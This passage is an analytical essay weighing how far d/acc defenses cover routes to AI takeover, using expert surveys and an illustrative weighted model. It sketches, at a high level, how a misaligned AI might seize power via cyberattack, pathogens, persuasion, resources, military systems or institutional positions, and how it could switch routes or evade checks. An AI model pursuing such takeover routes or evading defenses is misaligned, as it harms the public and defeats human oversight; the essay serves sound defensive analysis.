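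The researchers disagreed widely despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 percent or more, and 96 percent of researchers gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The scenarios also differ mainly in who acts and why. A hostile superintelligence could use a virus, a cyberattack or a job inside a company, so its probability can't be used to weight any of those routes. The high figure for "other" is still useful because it suggests that people who think about this professionally expect to have missed something.

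*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In total, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

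| Type of risk | Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | Chance with pragmatic measures | Nearest route to takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Several |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Cyber seizure, pathogens, military systems |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | Accumulation of resources |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Any |
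| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Persuasion |

The last column matches the routes only loosely. The study's "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers people who use AI to attack, while "dangerous capabilities" covers similar harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Power centralization" covers people and companies that own powerful AI, but not an AI that owns companies. "False information" means errors that AI spreads inadvertently, which is nearly the opposite of deliberate persuasion. An AI that abuses a position inside an institution has no category of its own. One related risk, overreliance on AI, ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top three concerns, but 20th out of 24 when specialists rated its severity.

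A catastrophe in this sense can also fall far short of a takeover. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage would meet the new threshold, even if engineers had everything running again within a month. The percentages also can't be added together, because one event could belong to several categories.

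Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be most worried about their own subject. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, particularly from misalignment and power centralization, which have no historical record to consult. The study is decent evidence that experts take power centralization about as seriously as weapons, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would take over.

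Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six risks, including cyber offense, biological and other weapons, and both sudden and gradual loss of control. A flowchart for each risk shows the steps from an initial hazard to the eventual harm. The flowcharts help people find places to intervene, but Chin doesn't estimate the probabilities of the steps. Counting published takeover stories wouldn't supply those probabilities, because the counts partly reflect which disasters are easy to describe.

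### An example with invented numbers

Even invented numbers can show which disagreements matter. Let each route's weight, w, be its share of all takeover risk if nobody installs any defenses, so that the weights add up to 1. Let c be d/acc's coverage of that route, as a fraction. Then

overall coverage = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆

The table uses the same coverage values with two sets of weights. Set A suits someone who mainly expects an attack from outside. Set B suits someone who finds the early part of *AI 2027* more convincing and expects trouble from AI that people have already let in.

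| Route | Coverage | Weight, set A | Contribution | Weight, set B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber seizure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 5.0% |
| Pathogens | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0% | 0.05 | 3.0% |
| Persuasion | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.0% | 0.15 | 3.0% |
| Accumulation of resources | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 1.25% |
| Robots and military systems | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Positions inside institutions | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5% | 0.35 | 3.5% |
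| **Total** | | **1.00** | **25.5%** | **1.00** | **about 16%** |

If the risk of takeover without defenses were 10 percent, d/acc would lower it to about 7.5 percent under set A and 8.4 percent under set B. That would be a lot for a program of air filters and better software to achieve, but most of the risk would remain.

The coverage values are rough judgments based on the evidence for each defense, and they assume that people have spent years installing it. For the defenses in place in 2026, 0.2 for cyber seizure and 0.1 for pathogens might be more accurate. The two sets of weights would then give similar totals, about 13 percent and 11 percent. The choice of weights matters more once the defenses are good.

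Under set A, total coverage depends mostly on how well hardening works, since cyber seizure supplies about half of it. The total is 18 percent with a pessimistic estimate of 0.2 for hardening's coverage and 33 percent with an optimistic estimate of 0.8. Under set B, the coverage of positions inside institutions matters most. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 would increase the total from about 16 to 27 percent, whereas perfect biodefense would add only 2 percentage points.

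Even if all three of Buterin's lines of defense (cyber, bio and information) worked perfectly, total coverage would be 58 percent under set A and 35 percent under set B, because the other three routes would still be almost fully open. Someone who accepts set B could therefore agree with everything Buterin says about verified code and clean air and still think that d/acc leaves most of the problem unsolved.

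Neither set gives any weight to unlisted routes. If these routes get a weight of 0.2, the median for "other" in the 2020 survey, and d/acc does nothing against them, the totals fall to about 20 percent and 13 percent. Assuming zero coverage is somewhat pessimistic, since an unknown plan might still need a step that some defense makes harder.

### When an AI can change its plan

The weights in the sum are fixed, as if the AI would choose a route without considering the defenses. A capable AI would probably take them into account.

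Suppose an AI has two usable routes, with a 0.30 chance of success on one and 0.25 on the other. An excellent defense then cuts the first to 0.03. The AI's best chance was

max(0.30, 0.25) = 0.30

and it is now

max(0.03, 0.25) = 0.25

A defense with 90 percent coverage of the best route has lowered the AI's chance of takeover by only a sixth. If we had weighted the two routes by their original chances, we would have calculated a reduction of 49 percent.

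This is substitution, and it makes the least covered route very important. If all six routes in the table started out equally promising, the AI could pick one where coverage is only 0.05. All of d/acc would then lower the AI's chance of success by 5 percent.

An AI that can fail without being noticed could try both of the routes above instead of choosing one. If the attempts were independent, the defense would cut its chance of succeeding at least once from 47.5 percent to about 27 percent. The defense helps more in this case, because it takes away one of two real attempts, but the AI still does better than if it had to choose one route.

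Human attackers sometimes switch methods when one is blocked. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Walter Enders and Todd Sandler examined two decades of terrorist attacks and found that metal detectors at airports sharply reduced hijackings, while other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Ordinary crime moves less. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in about a quarter of their observations, and about as often they found signs that nearby places had also become safer. A misaligned AI planning a takeover seems more like the terrorists, since it has a fixed aim and time to compare its options.

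An AI's circumstances may still limit which routes it can take. A model that writes software for an electricity company has access there, but it may have no money and no way to reach a biology laboratory. Blocking its one good route would then achieve almost as much as the weighted sum suggests. Switching between routes is a bigger problem with the hundreds of millions of AI workers that Karnofsky imagines, because they could explore every route at once.

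Forcing an AI onto a slower route also has some value, although an AI that nobody suspects can wait. An AI that could have seized a power grid in a week might instead have to spend years building a fortune. People could use those years to improve their tests for misalignment, or the AI's developer might replace it with a better model.

### Steps that several routes share

A defense at a step that several routes share is harder to avoid by switching routes. Suppose the same AI, with chances of 0.30 and 0.25, must rent computers without its developer's knowledge on both routes. If checks on customers cut each chance by 20 percent, to 0.24 and 0.20, the AI's best chance is 0.24. That is slightly lower than the 0.25 that remained after a defense cut a single route by 90 percent. A mediocre defense that covers every route can therefore help as much as an excellent one that covers only the AI's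 best route.

Checks on renting computers and hiring people could also raise the weighted totals. Suppose they removed 20 percent of the remaining risk on every route except positions inside institutions, where the AI already has computers and colleagues. The total would rise from 25.5 to about 38 percent under set A, and from about 16 to 27 percent under set B. Even 20 percent may be optimistic, because an AI could cheaply pay someone to pass an identity check. But these gains are comparable to what hardening contributes under set A, and they come from a defense that Buterin's three lines don't include.

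Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that because one model can help with hacking, weapons and disinformation, alignment research or better protection for its weights could reduce all three risks. Every route to takeover starts with a misaligned AI, so not building one, or detecting the misalignment in time, could block them all. D/acc deliberately focuses on later steps because its supporters doubt that everyone will get this first one right.

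The experts gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing harm. They gave comparatively little to the companies that supply computing power and data, which they also rated among the least vulnerable to harm. Those ratings make sense for most of the 24 risks, but they pose a problem for takeover, because a cloud company can check who is renting thousands of processors but has little reason to spend money on checks if it expects neither harm nor blame.

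Some defenses also depend on each other, which the table ignores by giving each route a separate coverage value. Biodefense, for example, relies on secure sensors and public trust. Suppose the sensors have a 0.8 chance of staying secure, people have a 0.7 chance of responding if they do, and biodefense achieves nothing otherwise. Its coverage would then be

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

This is too pessimistic, because filters and masks would keep some value in any case. But it suggests that spending on hardening also improves biodefense, and that a city with good air filters and insecure alarms is less protected than it seems.

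The attacker may also need two things at once. An AI that wanted to kill the people who run its power stations would need a working pathogen and robots to replace the workers. If each had an independent 0.5 chance of working, the plan would have a 0.25 chance of success, and halving either chance would halve the plan's chance too. A table that lists the whole plan under "pathogens" doesn't show how much limiting robots would help.

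### Biodefense and hardening at low weights

Clean air is worth more than the 3 points it contributes under set B, because the weights cover only AI takeover and clean air would also protect against ordinary pandemics. Four respiratory pandemics have each killed around a million people or more since 1918: the influenza pandemics that began in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and Covid. That is about one every 27 years, which implies roughly a 30 percent chance of another in any decade. If the risk of AI takeover in the same decade were 10 percent, and pathogens had their set B weight of 0.05, the chance of a takeover by pathogen would be 0.5 percent. An ordinary pandemic would then be about 60 times as likely as a takeover by pathogen.

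Takeover would be permanent, so it deserves far more weight than one pandemic, but the ordinary benefits of defensive technology could alone justify much of the spending. The case for hardening is equally strong, because criminals attack hospitals and banks every day. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their three greatest concerns. The most common choice, at 26.8 percent, was weapons and cyberattacks, a category that requires a human attacker.

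Preventing ordinary disasters might also make takeover harder. A government dealing with a pandemic and a failed power grid has less attention to spare for strange behavior in its software, and it may be more willing to give emergency powers to an AI that offers to help. Several moderate crises could leave a country unable to resist a takeover attempt it would otherwise have noticed. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is another reason not to judge a defense only by its row in the table.

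Because clean air and secure software have ordinary benefits, health ministries and insurers already have reasons to pay for them. A donor who cares mainly about takeover might therefore achieve more by funding work that nobody else wants to fund, such as a test of whether two companies' models would hide each other's misbehavior. This argument is weaker where the obvious funders withdraw, as the US government did from its mRNA vaccine projects.

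### Where d/acc money goes

Buterin has put $40 million into secure hardware, biodefense and cybersecurity, according to iProUP, which gives no breakdown. CVJ.CH's *Vitalik Buterin verkauft über 17'000 ETH für rund 35 Millionen Dollar* describes what may be largely the same money. In February 2026, Buterin sold 17,196 ether for about $35 million to spend over several years on open-source security, privacy and decentralized infrastructure. The projects he has in mind include open chip designs, encrypted messaging and air quality measurement.

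This spending closely matches two of his three lines. In the table, cyber seizure and pathogens together account for 35 percent of the weight under set A and 15 percent under set B. Secure hardware could also help a little with the neglected routes, for example by making a drone's stop switch harder to tamper with. But little in the published plans appears to address an AI that earns money legally or already has a job inside an institution.

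A much larger gift went elsewhere. Particle News, an aggregator and therefore a weak source, reports that in 2021 Buterin gave away a large amount of SHIB, a cryptocurrency that its promoters had sent him as a marketing stunt. He split most of it between an Indian Covid relief fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He expected the recipients to get $10–25 million for it, but says they cashed out roughly $500 million. He has since distanced himself from the institute's move toward cultural and political advocacy, and warns that lobbying with large pools of money can have unintended results and erode trust.

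Buterin's concern is reasonable, but law and policy matter most for the routes that d/acc covers worst. An engineer can improve an air filter without anyone's permission, but only governments can require cloud companies to check their customers or make armies fit separate stop links to their drones. The Future of Life Institute's years of campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons address a gap in Buterin's own spending, whether or not one likes the rest of its politics.

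Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, published by the Ethereum funding organization Gitcoin, claims that nobody has comprehensively mapped d/acc or checked which projects really defend anything. Gitcoin's early map places projects along two axes, from physical to digital technology and from survival to thriving, and Owocki wants to add energy as a third. The areas he lists include decentralized identity, formal verification, privacy, tools against deepfakes and open-source alternatives to monopoly platforms. Most are software, and none directly concerns military systems or AI employees. The open-source alternatives might make it somewhat harder for one AI to accumulate power, if people use them.

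Owocki would judge each project on whether the product works, whether it can sustain itself financially, and whether its success would help defenders. For the third test, he wants a two-sentence account of what attack the project defends against and how, which is close to asking which step of a route a defense acts on. He also asks whether attackers could use the product themselves, as when a privacy tool shields criminals. He doesn't ask what a blocked attacker would do instead, so a project could pass all his tests and still leave an equally good route open.

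Owocki thinks the Ethereum community should be the main funder, partly because successful d/acc would make Ethereum more valuable. That gives the community a good reason to spend money, but mostly on identity, privacy and secure code, which it would want anyway. He also proposes a mix of venture capital for companies that can make a profit and philanthropy for public goods. Investors will probably prefer funding deepfake detectors to funding procedures for running a substation by hand.

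Larger funders, such as those behind Project Glasswing and Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, have similar preferences. In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, but didn't say then how it would divide the money. Most funding for work on misaligned AI inside institutions comes from AI safety programs that don't use the d/acc label. One is AISI's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million for research on aligning and controlling AI.

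Under set B, another 0.1 of coverage is worth 3.5 points for positions inside institutions and half a point for pathogens. A donor who cared only about takeover should therefore choose the first if the two improvements cost the same, but they probably don't. A city can buy filters today and measure how much cleaner its air is, while nobody yet knows how to build a reliable test for a model that hides its aims. Money for the inside route would go largely to research that might fail, and the rest to a few routine measures that companies could adopt immediately, such as narrower permissions and outside audits. Even so, under set B a dollar spent on the inside route would reduce takeover risk as much as a dollar spent on biodefense if it added only a seventh as much coverage.
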